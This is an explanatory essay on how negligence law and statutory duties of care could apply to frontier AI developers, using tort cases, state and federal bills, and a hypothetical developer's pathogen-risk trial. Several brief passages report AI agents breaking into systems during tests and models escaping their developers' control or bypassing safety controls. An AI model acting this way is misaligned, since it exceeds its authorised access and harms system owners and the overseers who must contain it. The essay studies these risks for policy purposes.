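The best-known test of breach comes from a case about a sunken barge. In January 1944 the *Anna C* was moored at a Manhattan pier with a cargo of flour. Two men from a tug adjusted the barge's lines while moving other barges. Soon afterwards it drifted away and hit a tanker, whose propeller pierced its hull. Nearby tugs had pumps that could have kept it afloat, but nobody knew it was leaking. The barge's attendant had gone ashore 21 hours before it broke loose, and the court had to decide whether the owner had been careless to leave it unattended.

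In *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (Hand, 1947), Judge Learned Hand wrote that a barge owner's negligence depended on the probability that the barge would break away (P), the size of the resulting loss (L) and the burden of adequate precautions (B). The owner is negligent if B is less than P times L. Hand put no numbers into the formula. He reasoned that in a crowded wartime harbour, on a short January day, hurried workers might easily handle the lines badly, so the owner should have kept someone aboard during working hours. He also counted the attendant's freedom as part of the burden, since "the barge must not be the bargee's prison". The owner had to bear a third of the loss from the sinking.

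Few precautions remove a risk completely, so the burden of a precaution should be weighed against the part of the expected loss that it would avert. Suppose that Alder, the hypothetical developer, could spend $2 million on a test with a 50% chance of catching a flaw that could cause $500 million of damage. If the flaw has a 0.1% chance of causing the damage, the expected loss is $0.5 million and the test averts $0.25 million of it, so Alder can reasonably skip the test. If the chance is 5%, the expected loss is $25 million, the test averts $12.5 million, and skipping it is negligent. The burden and the benefit are equal at a probability of 0.8%.

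The burden can be much larger than the price of the test. If testing would delay the release by a month, costing Alder and its customers another $10 million, the test is worth running only if the probability is above 4.8%. A safeguard can also block useful work, as when a filter on questions about dangerous microbes stops a vaccine researcher from getting an answer. Ramakrishnan considers courts' ability to count such losses a major strength of negligence law.

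### When care includes finding out

The answer in Alder's case depends on whether the probability is nearer 0.1% or 5%, and nobody knows which it is. When a model fails a test for a dangerous ability, that is only weak evidence that it lacks the ability, and there are no records of past catastrophes from which to calculate a rate. Alder's own estimate may also be too low. Van der Merwe and colleagues warn of a "winner's curse", in which the companies most eager to release models are those that have most underestimated the danger.

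Alder can still use the formula with a range of estimates. Suppose it thinks there is a one-in-seven chance that the true figure is 5% and a six-in-seven chance that it is 0.1%. The average is 0.8%, so the test is just worth its cost. Alder would need to be fairly confident in the lower figure to justify skipping the test.

Now suppose Alder gives the higher figure only one chance in ten. The average falls to 0.59%, and the full test averts about $1.5 million of expected loss, less than its $2 million cost, so Alder can reasonably skip it. But suppose a $100,000 pilot study would show which figure is right. If the pilot pointed to 5%, Alder would run the full test and avert $12.5 million of expected loss, a net saving of $10.5 million. A one-in-ten chance of that saving is worth about $1 million, roughly ten times the cost of the pilot. So Alder may be taking reasonable care if it skips the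 full test, but only if it runs the pilot first.

Reasonable care includes looking into a question when a little work could change a high-stakes decision. A developer can do this only for questions it knows to ask. *Black Boxes, Clear Duties*, on the Blog of the APA, uses the philosopher Torsten Wilholt's distinction between conscious ignorance, which is what people know they don't know, and opaque ignorance, which is what they can't yet imagine. Developers know that models often behave badly in conditions unlike their training, so they can test for that.

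### What other developers do

A jury can also look to industry custom, which is more concrete than an estimated probability. The leading case on custom also concerns learning of a danger. In March 1928 two tugs, each towing three coal barges from Virginia to New York, passed a sheltered anchorage in Delaware in fair weather. A gale struck the next day, and each tug lost a barge. The government's weather station had broadcast a warning the evening before, but neither tug had a working radio. The owner had supplied none, and the masters' own sets were broken. Only one company on the coast regularly equipped its tugs with radios.

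In *The T.J. Hooper* (Hand, 1932), the same judge held the tugs' owner liable. He accepted that common practice is usually reasonable, but wrote that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged". He held that the operators who thought a radio necessary were right and the others were "too slack". A radio lets a tug's master learn of a danger in time to avoid it, as a capability test does for a developer.

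The comparison has limits, because a suitable radio was cheap and fairly reliable in 1932, while many tests of AI models are neither. But the case still counts against a developer whose only excuse for skipping a cheap and useful test is that its rivals skipped it too.

Because there are so few frontier developers, the practice of one or two can greatly affect what counts as reasonable care. Anthropic at first gave Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, and Ramakrishnan notes that OpenAI has also released powerful models in stages. A third company that released a similar model to everyone at once would have to explain why it had not staged the release.

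Courts usually defer more to doctors and lawyers. A doctor who follows an established school of practice is generally not negligent, even if most doctors disagree with it. Choi suggests that this "customary care" standard may suit AI better than ordinary reasonable care, because methods change quickly and experts disagree. For example, the US government's main guide to AI risk says there is no consensus on how to measure risk reliably. Under this standard, experts would have to explain the industry's customs in court, and courts could still punish obviously unacceptable practices.

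Judging developers by customary care would make lawsuits more predictable, but it would let a few companies set the standard for their own conduct. In medicine, thousands of independent practitioners can criticise a bad custom, and they have long records of patient outcomes. Frontier AI has neither safeguard, so the approach in *The T.J. Hooper* seems better for severe risks.

Either standard requires the plaintiff to find out what other developers do. SB 53 should help, because it makes large developers publish their frameworks, and a plaintiff can now compare the defendant's precautions with those of its rivals.

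### What the developer promised

Alder's own safety framework may be even better evidence. If Alder wrote in it that it would run a microbe trial with expert help before every release, and then skipped the trial, the plaintiff can argue that Alder itself thought the trial necessary and affordable.

American courts generally let juries see a company's internal rules but do not treat them as the legal standard of care. If they did, the most cautious companies would face the strictest standard. A jury could find that Alder took reasonable care even though it broke its framework, perhaps because it replaced the promised trial with a better one. It could also find that Alder kept every promise but was careless because the promises were too weak.

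A framework can also help show what would have happened if Alder had run the test. In *The T.J. Hooper*, the master of one tug testified that he would have taken shelter if he had heard the evening forecast. If Alder says in its framework that it will hold back any model that gives novices substantial help with dangerous microbes, its lawyers can hardly argue that managers would have ignored a test result showing such help.

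Breaking a law is stronger evidence of negligence than breaking a promise. According to van der Merwe and colleagues, courts often treat breaking a statute as powerful or even conclusive proof of negligence if the statute was meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred. But SB 53 mostly requires disclosure, and a victim would usually struggle to show that a missing report, rather than a missing safeguard, caused the injury.

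### The exact danger or the kind of harm

Whether a harm was foreseeable can depend on how specifically a court describes it. Courts look for a description somewhere between the general risk that somebody might get hurt, which any developer can foresee, and the exact answer that gives a criminal the missing step, which no developer can. Choi writes that the precise manner of the injury doesn't matter as long as the developer should have foreseen its general nature.

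In the earlier case, Alder's clumsy prompts failed to reveal its model's ability to help a user make a pathogen. Alder could still foresee that a frontier model might help a novice make a biological weapon, because other developers had said so publicly. According to Ramakrishnan, OpenAI reported in February 2025 that its models were close to giving novices meaningful help with known biological threats, and in June 2026 that one of them could give that help.

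Van der Merwe and colleagues think such warnings make serious misuse look foreseeable. They also caution that judges can interpret foreseeability loosely, and sometimes call an injury unforeseeable because they think making the defendant pay would be unfair.

Rane points out in *The Foreseeability Paradox* that what a developer can foresee depends largely on how carefully it has studied its own model. A rule based only on what Alder knew would reward it for not studying its model. Rane therefore wants courts to ask whether the developer should have known. Alder probably should have known if a competent biologist could have written better prompts in a few days.

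The law professor Gabriel Weil argues that negligence law fails when no existing test could have revealed a danger, because a court cannot name a reasonable precaution that the developer left out. Ramakrishnan replies that releasing the model can itself be the careless act. In 2014, for example, Pennsylvania's highest court held that a drug company breaches its duty if it sells a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. Ramakrishnan found no case in which an AI developer had argued in its defence that its model's dangerous behaviour was impossible to predict or prevent. Developers instead say they took reasonable precautions. A company that admitted to releasing a model it could not control would risk punitive damages, which courts add to compensation to punish outrageous conduct.

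Ramakrishnan is right that "nobody could have predicted it" is a weak defence when the developer knew its model might do something dangerous. But unlike a drug that nobody should take, a useful model has benefits, and a jury would struggle to weigh them against a risk that nobody can measure. The plaintiff would have a better case by pointing to precautions that work even if the developer has not found the danger, such as releasing the model to a few customers first and checking how they use it.

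### When a criminal uses the model

Alder did not make the pathogen. Defendants in this position often argue that a criminal's free choice relieves them of responsibility for an injury their carelessness helped cause. Courts tend to accept this argument only if the misuse was unforeseeable.

The *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary of American tort law, adds that a crime does not excuse the defendant if the likelihood of that crime made their conduct careless. If the only reason to install a filter is that someone might try to make a weapon, Alder can't use such an attempt to excuse its failure to install one.

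Ramakrishnan cites a 2008 case in which Florida's supreme court recognised that an organisation holding anthrax has a duty to guard against someone stealing it and using it to kill. The theft of a dangerous model's weights would be a fairly close parallel.

Losing anthrax is a weaker analogy for selling a model to the public. Courts have often ruled that sellers of ordinary goods have no duty to prevent their customers' misconduct. For example, car dealers don't have to check that a buyer has a driving licence. Some courts have rejected claims against gun manufacturers even when the misuse was foreseeable, partly because the courts thought liability would be bad for society or hard to administer. Van der Merwe and colleagues expect states to disagree about the liability of AI developers, as they have about that of gun manufacturers.

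Whether a developer has failed to take reasonable care probably depends on the kind of help its model gives. Ramakrishnan imagines a model that teaches programming so well that a beginner learns enough to rob an online wallet, and finds it implausible that the developer should be liable merely for releasing the model. The AI entrepreneur Andrew Ng argues that developers should be liable only for specific applications, never for the underlying models. Ramakrishnan calls a complete exemption indefensible. A programming tutor is useful to almost everyone who has one, whereas few people need step-by-step help with a dangerous pathogen, and those who do could apply for special access.

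Choi thinks a developer has a stronger argument that harm was unforeseeable when a third party has retrained the model and it now behaves very differently. If a university carelessly retrains Alder's model to diagnose rare diseases, a misdiagnosed patient should probably sue the university. Alder's defence is weaker if it published the weights knowing that people could easily remove the safeguards.

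Alder will have little success blaming the model itself. Choi argues that a developer remains responsible for releasing a volatile system without proper controls, even if it could not foresee the specific harm. California has gone further with a law that stops defendants from using an AI system's autonomy as a defence.

### Proving that the missing precaution mattered

Even a plaintiff who proves carelessness can lose on causation. Suppose that in the $2 million test example the chance of damage was 5%, Alder skipped the test, and the flaw caused $500 million of damage. Skipping the test was clearly negligent. But the victims must prove that the test would more likely than not have prevented their losses, which means a probability above 50%, and the test catches the flaw in exactly half of all cases. On a strict reading, the victims in this and every similar case would lose, although the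 test would have prevented the losses in half of those cases.

Weil considers this kind of proof a serious obstacle to suing AI developers. Ramakrishnan answers that courts often relax the requirement when the carelessness is clear. In a 1998 case, the federal judge Guido Calabresi reasoned that if an act is negligent because it makes a certain kind of accident more likely, and that kind of accident happens, a jury may infer that the act caused it. In 1962, an appeals court made a shipping company pay full damages for a captain's decision not to search for a sailor who had fallen overboard, even though the crew had last seen him more than five hours before noticing he was missing. Alder's victims might well succeed under these rulings, but they would need a judge who was willing to relax the usual rule.

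If Alder runs the model on its own servers, records of the attacker's conversations may be available to link the attack to the model. If the attacker downloaded the weights, there may be no record.

Ramakrishnan proposes a "behavioral malfunction doctrine" to make breach easier to prove. If a model did something that would be a crime or a deliberate wrong if a person did it, jurors could infer from this alone that the developer had been careless. Even this doctrine might not have helped Hugging Face after OpenAI's agents broke in. Ramakrishnan notes that tort law offers no remedy when a model gets into a database but does no tangible damage, even if the owner spends heavily on investigating.

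### Delay, and losses too large to pay

A negligence claim can take years, sometimes decades, to reach a final judgment, and most viable claims settle first. Van der Merwe and colleagues point out that this slows the development of the law, because courts can set precedents only in the cases that reach them. A frontier model may be obsolete long before a court decides whether its developer tested it properly. The prospect of a long and expensive lawsuit gives developers some reason to be careful, but no guidance on which tests to run.

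The most serious limit is that a company can't pay more than it has. Ramakrishnan gives the example of a developer with $5 billion in assets whose model could cause $200 billion of damage. The developer can choose among three safety programmes. The table adds the expected losses to the public and the developer under each programme, assuming the developer pays everything it has if the damage occurs.

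| Safety programme | Cost | Chance of the damage | Expected loss to the public | Expected payment by the developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 2% | $4 billion | $100 million |
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $2 billion | $50 million |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $1 billion | $25 million |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $200 million | $5 million |

Under the Hand formula, a careful developer would choose the comprehensive programme, which costs $150 million more than the advanced one but reduces expected losses by another $800 million. A developer that cares only about its own money would choose the basic programme if it had to pay after every catastrophe, because its total expected cost would be only $60 million.

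Ramakrishnan argues that negligence law improves matters because a developer that takes reasonable care owes no damages. The figures partly support this. If a court would accept the advanced programme as reasonable, the developer would choose it, since $50 million is less than $60 million. But if the court would accept only the comprehensive programme, the developer would save $140 million by choosing the basic one and risking bankruptcy. The incentive therefore fails at the level of care the formula recommends. A richer developer would have more to lose, but Ramakrishnan also considers harms of a trillion dollars or more, which few companies could pay for.

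*Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* argues that current US law falls short partly because it tightly restricts punitive damages. Larger awards after small accidents, when developers would still have the money to pay, could make them more careful before a large accident.

Delay and bankruptcy can also make each other worse. After a catastrophe, a developer that expects a court judgment to bankrupt it several years later has little more to lose. Ramakrishnan warns that it might take bigger risks, such as racing to build a more powerful model, in the hope of earning enough to survive the judgment.

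## How could a law require care before anyone is harmed?

The police can fine a driver for texting at the wheel even if the driver hits nobody. A legislature can similarly write a duty of care for AI developers into a statute and make the breach itself unlawful. The state can then act against a careless developer without showing that anyone was hurt or that better care would have prevented the injury.

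For half a century, workplace safety law has required care before anyone is harmed. Britain's Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 requires employers to protect their staff and the public from risks their work creates, as far as is reasonably practicable. Inspectors used it to prosecute the Science Museum in London for neglecting its cooling towers, where the bacteria that cause legionnaires' disease can grow. The museum argued that prosecutors had to prove that the bacteria had been present where passers-by could breathe them in. In 1993 the Court of Appeal held that a possibility of danger was enough.

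### Who owes the duty, and for which risks

Legislatures have drafted very different duties of this kind for AI and online services. California's SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in September 2024, and the original version of New York's RAISE Act dealt with catastrophes caused by frontier models. Colorado's AI Act, passed in 2024, dealt with discrimination by software that helps decide who gets a job, a loan or a home. The UK's Online Safety Act 2023 covers search engines and the websites and apps where people post content. Of the four duties in the table, only the British one has taken effect.

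| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | Colorado's AI Act (2024 text) | RAISE (original bill) | UK Online Safety Act (in force) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who owes the duty | Developers of models that cost over $100 million to train, or over $10 million to adapt | Developers and deployers of "high-risk" systems | Developers that have spent over $100 million on computing to train frontier models | Online platforms and search engines |
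| Risks | Mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage | Discrimination | At least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage | Illegal content; harm to children |
| Standard | Reasonable care; no release at unreasonable risk | Reasonable care | Appropriate safeguards; no release at unreasonable risk | Proportionate measures |
| Enforcer | Attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general | Ofcom, the communications regulator |
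| Highest fine | 10% of the model's training compute cost, then 30% | $20,000 per violation | $10 million, then $30 million | £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher |

The two frontier bills identified developers by how much they spent. The original RAISE bill would have imposed the full duty on a start-up that had spent $150 million on training and sold nothing, but the amended act's heavier duties apply only above $500 million in revenue. An earlier New York State Senate print of the bill also counted a smaller model as a frontier model if a developer had trained it on the outputs of a larger one. Without that rule, a company could have copied most of a frontier model's abilities into a cheaper model that fell below the computing threshold.

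A law can also specify in advance when a developer is responsible for harm that criminals cause with its model. Under the same version of the bill, harm inflicted by another person counted against the developer only if the developer's activities had made the harm "substantially easier or more likely". That test would cover a model that supplies the missing step in making a weapon, but not one that repeats information found in any library.

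The statutes in the table protect the public in general, and an official enforces them, whereas in negligence the victims sue. The official can therefore act before anyone is harmed, but if the official does nothing, nobody else can enforce the duty. New York City's law on hiring software went largely unenforced for this reason.

### When the duty begins

SB 1047 would have applied earliest. Before training began, a developer would have had to protect the model against theft, be able to shut it down completely and adopt a written safety protocol. The original RAISE bill applied before a developer "deployed" a model, and it counted the developer's own use as deployment, except for training, evaluation and legal compliance. An engineer who used the model to write the company's other software would have been deploying it. Under the amended act, deployment means making the model available to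 someone outside the company.

The break-ins of 2026 happened during tests, so a duty of care that begins at release would not have covered them. Even the original RAISE bill exempted evaluation from its release ban. If the duty began with training, it could require a developer to check that its test environment is sealed.

### Care, risk and the burden of proof

An early version of SB 1047 required developers to give "reasonable assurance" that a model would not cause a catastrophe. In August 2024, an amendment changed this to "reasonable care". It is much easier for a developer to show that it acted carefully than to show what a model will never do. The final text also required courts to consider factors including the quality of the developer's safety protocol, whether the developer had followed it, how it compared with rivals' protocols, and how rigorously the developer had investigated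 the risk.

The bans on release in SB 1047 and the original RAISE bill went further, because they depended on how dangerous the model was as well as on how the developer had behaved. Alder might take every known precaution and still have a model too dangerous to release. A duty of reasonable care alone might allow Alder to release it. A legislature that wants to cap the risk has to write that limit into the law separately.

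The state normally has to prove a breach, but under Britain's workplace safety law, once prosecutors have shown a risk, the employer has to prove that it could not reasonably have done more. Colorado's 2024 text instead favored companies, presuming that a company had taken reasonable care if it had complied with the act's more specific rules, such as those on documentation. When nobody knows whether a model is dangerous, neither side can prove much, so the side with the burden of proof often loses.

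### Fines and orders

A fine imposed before any harm occurs makes a developer think about safety earlier than a lawsuit would. But a court order can stop a dangerous release, which a fine cannot undo afterward. The original RAISE bill let the attorney general seek both for any breach of its safety rules. SB 1047 was amended in August, before it reached the governor, so that the state could seek the large fines only if a violation had caused harm or posed an imminent threat to public safety. The state could still ask a court to order compliance. Anthropic was among those who had asked lawmakers to limit enforcement before harm occurs.

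Under the Online Safety Act, Ofcom can demand information, commission an expert report on a company and ask a court to block a service in Britain. In October 2025 it imposed its first fine under the Act, £20,000 on the message board 4chan for ignoring requests for information. A regulator can't judge whether a company has been careful until the company answers its questions, so a law that creates a duty of care also has to penalise companies that don't answer.

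### Why three of the four duties are not law

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 mainly because of its scope. He objected that it regulated the most expensive models, when smaller specialised ones might be just as dangerous, and that it applied regardless of whether a system was used in a high-risk setting. Neither objection is an argument against requiring care itself.

Colorado's duty was to take effect in February 2026. Lawmakers postponed it to the end of June, then replaced the act in May, before the duty had applied to anyone. The new law, which takes effect in January 2027, focuses on telling people when software influences an important decision about them and explaining decisions that go against them. It contains no general duty of reasonable care.

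New York made a similar change to its RAISE bill, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 after legislators had agreed to rewrite it. The New York State Legislature's amended text replaces the original article and drops the ban on releases that pose an unreasonable risk. A large developer must instead write, implement and "comply with" its own safety framework, so the law holds it to the level of care it has promised. The new text also cuts the maximum fines by 90% and removes a rule that developers record their tests in enough detail for other people to repeat them. New York can still bar a large developer from operating a frontier model in the state, but only for missing paperwork or unpaid fees.

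In both states, legislators kept the disclosure requirements but dropped the duty of care. One likely reason is that a company can tell in advance whether it has complied with a disclosure rule.

### The Senate talks

In September 2026 a federal duty of care looked possible for a few weeks. The negotiators were John Thune, the Republican Senate majority leader; Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of the Senate Commerce Committee; and Amy Klobuchar, the leading Democrat in the talks. On 11 September, *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* (Rozen, 2026) reported that companies would have to design the most advanced models with the goal of preventing "catastrophic risks". The negotiators also wanted to let the government block the release of a model it considered unsafe, though a company could challenge the decision in federal court. States could no longer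 enforce their own laws on some of the same risks. The report relied on unnamed Senate aides and other people close to the talks.

Three days later, in *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe*, Rozen (2026) described how the duty might work. The commerce secretary could demand proof that a developer was taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, and could send government auditors to test its products. Under negligence law, nobody can demand such proof until someone is injured. But Rozen could not find out what would count as "reasonable". The reports also did not explain whether a developer would break the law by failing to produce the proof, or what the secretary could do if the proof was weak.

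The negotiators had published no text by mid-September. They were arguing over who would run the safety tests, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). Klobuchar wanted developers to work with government experts, while Maria Cantwell, the Commerce Committee's senior Democrat, wanted scientists at the national laboratories to test the most powerful models.

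Expectations for the bill changed within days. On 10 September, Gold's *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (2026) reported that senators might introduce a bill the following week. Within a day, Gold's *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (2026) described a dispute over how far the bill should go. On 14 September, President Trump said the government already had adequate powers over technology companies, which suggested he would not sign a bill with new rules for AI.

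The talks were at a standstill by 29 September, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026). Cruz told Everett and Gold that the two parties had not agreed on a bill, and that any committee vote would have to wait for the "lame duck" session between the November election and the new Congress in January. In early December, during that session, Congress had still not passed a duty of care. Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) describes AI bills still in committee while members of Congress previewed their plans for the new year.

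### Anthropic's draft and Cantwell's framework

Two other proposals appeared in October. On the 16th, Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) explains that the bill would let the government block a model only if the risk was both foreseeable and imminent. The risk would have to involve more than $1 billion of damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, and come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that had escaped its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court first, and no other agency or official could suspend a model.

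Outside evaluators would check the models and report an imminent risk to the department within 72 hours. They would have to register, but they could certify their own competence. According to *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026), the department could never set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, predicts that evaluators would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits.

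Hashim also criticises the instructions to the court. Judges would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluators, and would have to consider how a blocking order might harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, points out that the draft does not tell them to consider the harm from leaving the model available. Judges could still consider that harm, but if the law lists only the harms from blocking a model, they may give those more weight.

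The imminence requirement is a bigger obstacle to preventing harm. After Alder's small microbe trial, the department couldn't show that an attack was imminent, because nobody would know whether the model helps novices or whether anyone intends to use it for an attack. By the time the department could show both, people might already be ill. The FRONTIER Act's power to suspend a model has the same weakness because it also requires an imminent risk. But under that bill, the commerce secretary could suspend the model without going to court, and a licensed verifier would already have judged the developer's safeguards.

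Anthropic has some reason to want a judge involved, because an official who can stop a release can use that power to punish a company for its politics. Hashim attributes the draft partly to the executive branch's treatment of Anthropic. Letting an official suspend sales briefly, with a prompt hearing to follow, would guard against abuse and keep the model off the market while the dispute is argued.

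Hashim does credit the draft with better provisions than the FRONTIER Act on company security, models that escape from tests, and AI that automates AI research. Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said the wording on overriding state laws was "not precise enough" and would change. He suggested that later proposals would deal with some of the other criticisms.

Senator Maria Cantwell published a framework of six principles on 7 October. Under the framework, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, would set safety standards for frontier models and update them as risks changed, according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026). Government and outside testers would test the models continuously, and independent auditors would confirm that developers met the standards. Models would face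 closer review if they had dangerous abilities or could improve themselves in ways that might bypass safety controls.

Cantwell's approach would define care as meeting a public standard that an agency can revise. Anthropic's draft has no such standard. But Cantwell's framework is not a bill, and it does not specify how the standard would be enforced, so it is not yet clear whether a developer that failed a test would have to stop. An aide to the committee's Democrats said enforcement might include civil or criminal penalties.

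### Is "reasonable" too vague?

The main objection to a general duty is that a company cannot know in advance what the duty requires. Alder's managers could ask three lawyers whether a trial with 40 volunteers is enough and get conflicting answers. A regulator who dislikes Alder could call it careless and excuse a rival for the same conduct. A cautious company might spend heavily on precautions that no court would have demanded, while a reckless one might skip needed precautions and hope for a lenient judge.

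Fixed rules avoid this, but they become outdated. Suppose a legislature had required developers in 2024 to run a specific set of hacking tests and add safeguards to any model that scored above a set threshold. Within two years the tests would have been too easy for the best models. A developer can also comply with a list and ignore what is missing from it. If the law named 20 pathogens, Alder could filter questions about those and leave questions about another dangerous pathogen unfiltered.

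American workplace law shows that courts can uphold a general duty. Since 1970 employers have had to keep workplaces free from "recognized hazards" that are likely to cause death or serious injury. To prove a violation, the government has to show that a feasible precaution was available. After a killer whale drowned a trainer at SeaWorld in Florida in 2010, the government cited the company for letting trainers get too close to the whales during shows. SeaWorld argued that it had no fair warning of what the law required. In 2014 a federal appeals court upheld the citation, partly because SeaWorld could have anticipated having to use precautions it had already adopted after earlier incidents. Similarly, a frontier developer that vets the users of one dangerous model would have trouble claiming surprise when a regulator expects it to vet the users of the next.

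The objection is stronger against vague orders than against vague duties. The Federal Trade Commission ordered LabMD, a medical testing company, to create a "reasonably designed" data security programme after a file on about 9,300 patients turned up on a file-sharing network. In 2018 an appeals court threw the order out because it did not specify what LabMD had to do. If a regulator finds Alder careless, it should order something definite, such as a filter on questions about specified microbes by a set date.

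Road law combines speed limits with a general offence of careless driving, because a legal 30 miles an hour can still be too fast in fog. Frontier AI needs the same combination. Fixed rules can set minimum requirements, such as tests for a short list of dangers and a way to shut the model down. A general duty of care covers what those rules miss, and a regulator can issue guidance on what the duty currently requires and update that guidance each year.

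### Standards, codes and safety cases

Technical standards could provide much of that guidance. *Catastrophic Liability* argues that voluntary frameworks such as NIST's guide to AI risk already have some legal force in the United States, because courts can use them to decide what was reasonable. A statute could make this effect more predictable by naming the standards that count.

Aviation shows how precise a standard can be. Under DO-178C, the main standard for aircraft software, engineers trace each requirement to the code that implements it and the tests that check it, leaving a record that inspectors can follow. Software must meet 71 objectives if its failure could bring down the aircraft, and none if its failure would have no effect on safety. This method works poorly for a frontier model because its developer never wrote requirements for most of the things it can do. For example, inspectors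 can't point to a piece of code that lets the model help with microbes. The method works better for the ordinary software around the model, such as filters, access controls and the software that isolates a test environment.

Britain uses codes of practice to require care from online platforms before anyone is harmed. The government first proposed a single duty of care in 2019, but Parliament passed a set of narrower duties. Ofcom writes codes that list measures, and a platform that adopts the relevant ones counts as complying with the duty they address. It can choose other measures if it records what it did and why. The Online Safety Act Network, a campaign group, objects that a platform can find a serious risk and do nothing about it because no measure in the codes applies. This gap would be serious for frontier models because new dangers appear faster than officials can write codes. Under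 a better rule, following the code would protect a developer only against complaints about dangers it neither knew about nor should have known about. The EU's code for general-purpose models has less of this problem because signatories must identify and assess risks themselves.

A safety case requires the company to do more of the work. It is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. British regulators began requiring one for every offshore oil and gas installation after the Piper Alpha platform exploded in 1988, killing 167 people. Alder's safety case might claim that its model will not enable a novice to make a pathogen. Alder could support that claim by showing that the model lacks the ability. Otherwise it would have to show that its filter and its checks on users would stop a determined novice, and a regulator could challenge each step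 of that argument.

Companies can write bad safety cases too. In 2006 a British Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board, although contractors had recently completed a safety case for the fleet. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found in 2009 that the people who prepared the safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe and missed the dangers that mattered. *Catastrophic Liability* quotes research that found a similar habit in Japan's nuclear industry before the Fukushima accident and called it "strategic overlooking of 'uncomfortable knowledge'". A regulator needs people with the skill and time to look for what a safety case leaves out. It should also ask for evidence against the safety case's conclusion, such as failed tests and objections from staff.

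### A duty for Alder, clause by clause

Suppose in Alder's trial, biologists judged 11 of the 20 plans written with the model to be workable, and 6 of the 20 written with only the web. The difference is 25 percentage points, but with so few volunteers the 95% confidence interval runs from about −5 to 55. The model may help novices a great deal or not at all. Alder wants to release it in a month. A statute for this situation might contain the following clauses.

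*1. A developer that has spent more than $100 million on training must take reasonable care to protect the public from catastrophic harm, including harm caused by a criminal with substantial help from its model.* Alder owes this duty even if it has no revenue yet. It can't avoid the duty by arguing that any attack would be someone else's crime.

*2. The duty begins when training begins and applies to testing and internal use.* Alder's staff have used the model for two months, so Alder should already have allowed only the people running the trial to ask it about dangerous microbes, and kept records of what everyone else asked.

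*3. Before release, the developer must test for every danger on the regulator's list, using methods that a competent expert would accept.* Biological weapons are on the list, so Alder could not have avoided the awkward result by cancelling the trial.

*4. If there is credible reason to suspect a dangerous ability, the developer must treat the model as having it until better evidence shows otherwise.* This is the most important clause because it governs what Alder does while it is unclear whether the model has the ability. Alder may release the model with a filter and give vetted biologists fuller access, or wait and run a larger trial. The trial would need about 60 volunteers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of 25 points. If recruiting and testing them took six weeks, many companies would choose the filter.

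The word "credible" is as open to argument as "reasonable", so the regulator would have to publish examples. A sizeable difference in a small trial or a clear finding about a rival's similar model should count as credible, but a single alarming answer that nobody can reproduce should not.

*5. The developer must give the regulator a safety case 30 days before release. Following the regulator's code is evidence of reasonable care, except for dangers that the code did not cover and that the developer knew or should have known about.* Alder can't claim that its model lacks the ability, so its safety case has to rest on the filter. Alder reports that specialists spent 200 hours trying to get past the filter and succeeded twice, and explains how it fixed both weaknesses. The regulator can send its own specialists to try.

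*6. In a dispute, the regulator must show the reason for suspicion, and the developer must then show that its precautions are adequate.* Suppose Alder removes the filter because it thinks the filter annoys too many customers. If the regulator had to prove that the model helps novices, it would lose, because a trial with 40 volunteers can't prove that. Under this clause, the regulator only has to present the trial results, and Alder then has to justify removing the filter. This is harsh on a developer whose model turns out to be harmless, but Alder, unlike the regulator, has the model, data and staff to settle the question.

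*7. The regulator may stop a release for up to 30 days. A longer stop needs a court order, and the court must weigh the harm from delay against the harm from release. Any order must name the precautions that would end it.* The regulator stops the release and names restoring the filter as the precaution that would end the order. Alder can restore it and release the model the next day. If Alder contests the order instead, it starts the larger trial. The trial takes six weeks, so the regulator has to ask a judge to extend the stop for the last two. The judge hears from experts on epidemics and from a vaccine laboratory that wants the model.

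If 21 of 60 volunteers with the model wrote workable plans in the larger trial, against 19 of 60 without it, the interval for the difference would still run from about −14 to 20 percentage points. A substantial effect would remain possible, so the result wouldn't support an announcement that the model gives no help, though Alder's managers would want to make one. The regulator could reasonably let Alder drop the vetting, which delays customers, and keep the filter, which few customers notice.

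*8. A developer that breaches the duty may be fined up to 3% of its worldwide revenue or 10% of what it spent training the model, whichever is higher, whether or not anyone was harmed.* A start-up with no sales that had spent $400 million on training could be fined $40 million for releasing the model without the filter, even if nobody misused it.

If Alder planned to publish the model's weights, it would have fewer choices under clause 4, because it could no longer rely on the filter. Alder would have to wait for the larger trial, and a result as uncertain as 21 against 19 might not be enough.

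## What would a duty of care require of chatbot companies?

Bereaved parents have already sued chatbot companies, and the duty of care with the broadest political support is a duty to protect children online. In August 2026 a US Senate committee unanimously approved the Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA) (Hagen, *Senate panel approves Blumenthal's Kids Online Safety Act*, 2026). It would require online platforms to take reasonable care to protect minors. The full Senate passed an earlier version by 91 votes to 3, according to The Washington Times (2026), but it stalled in the House, partly because of that duty.

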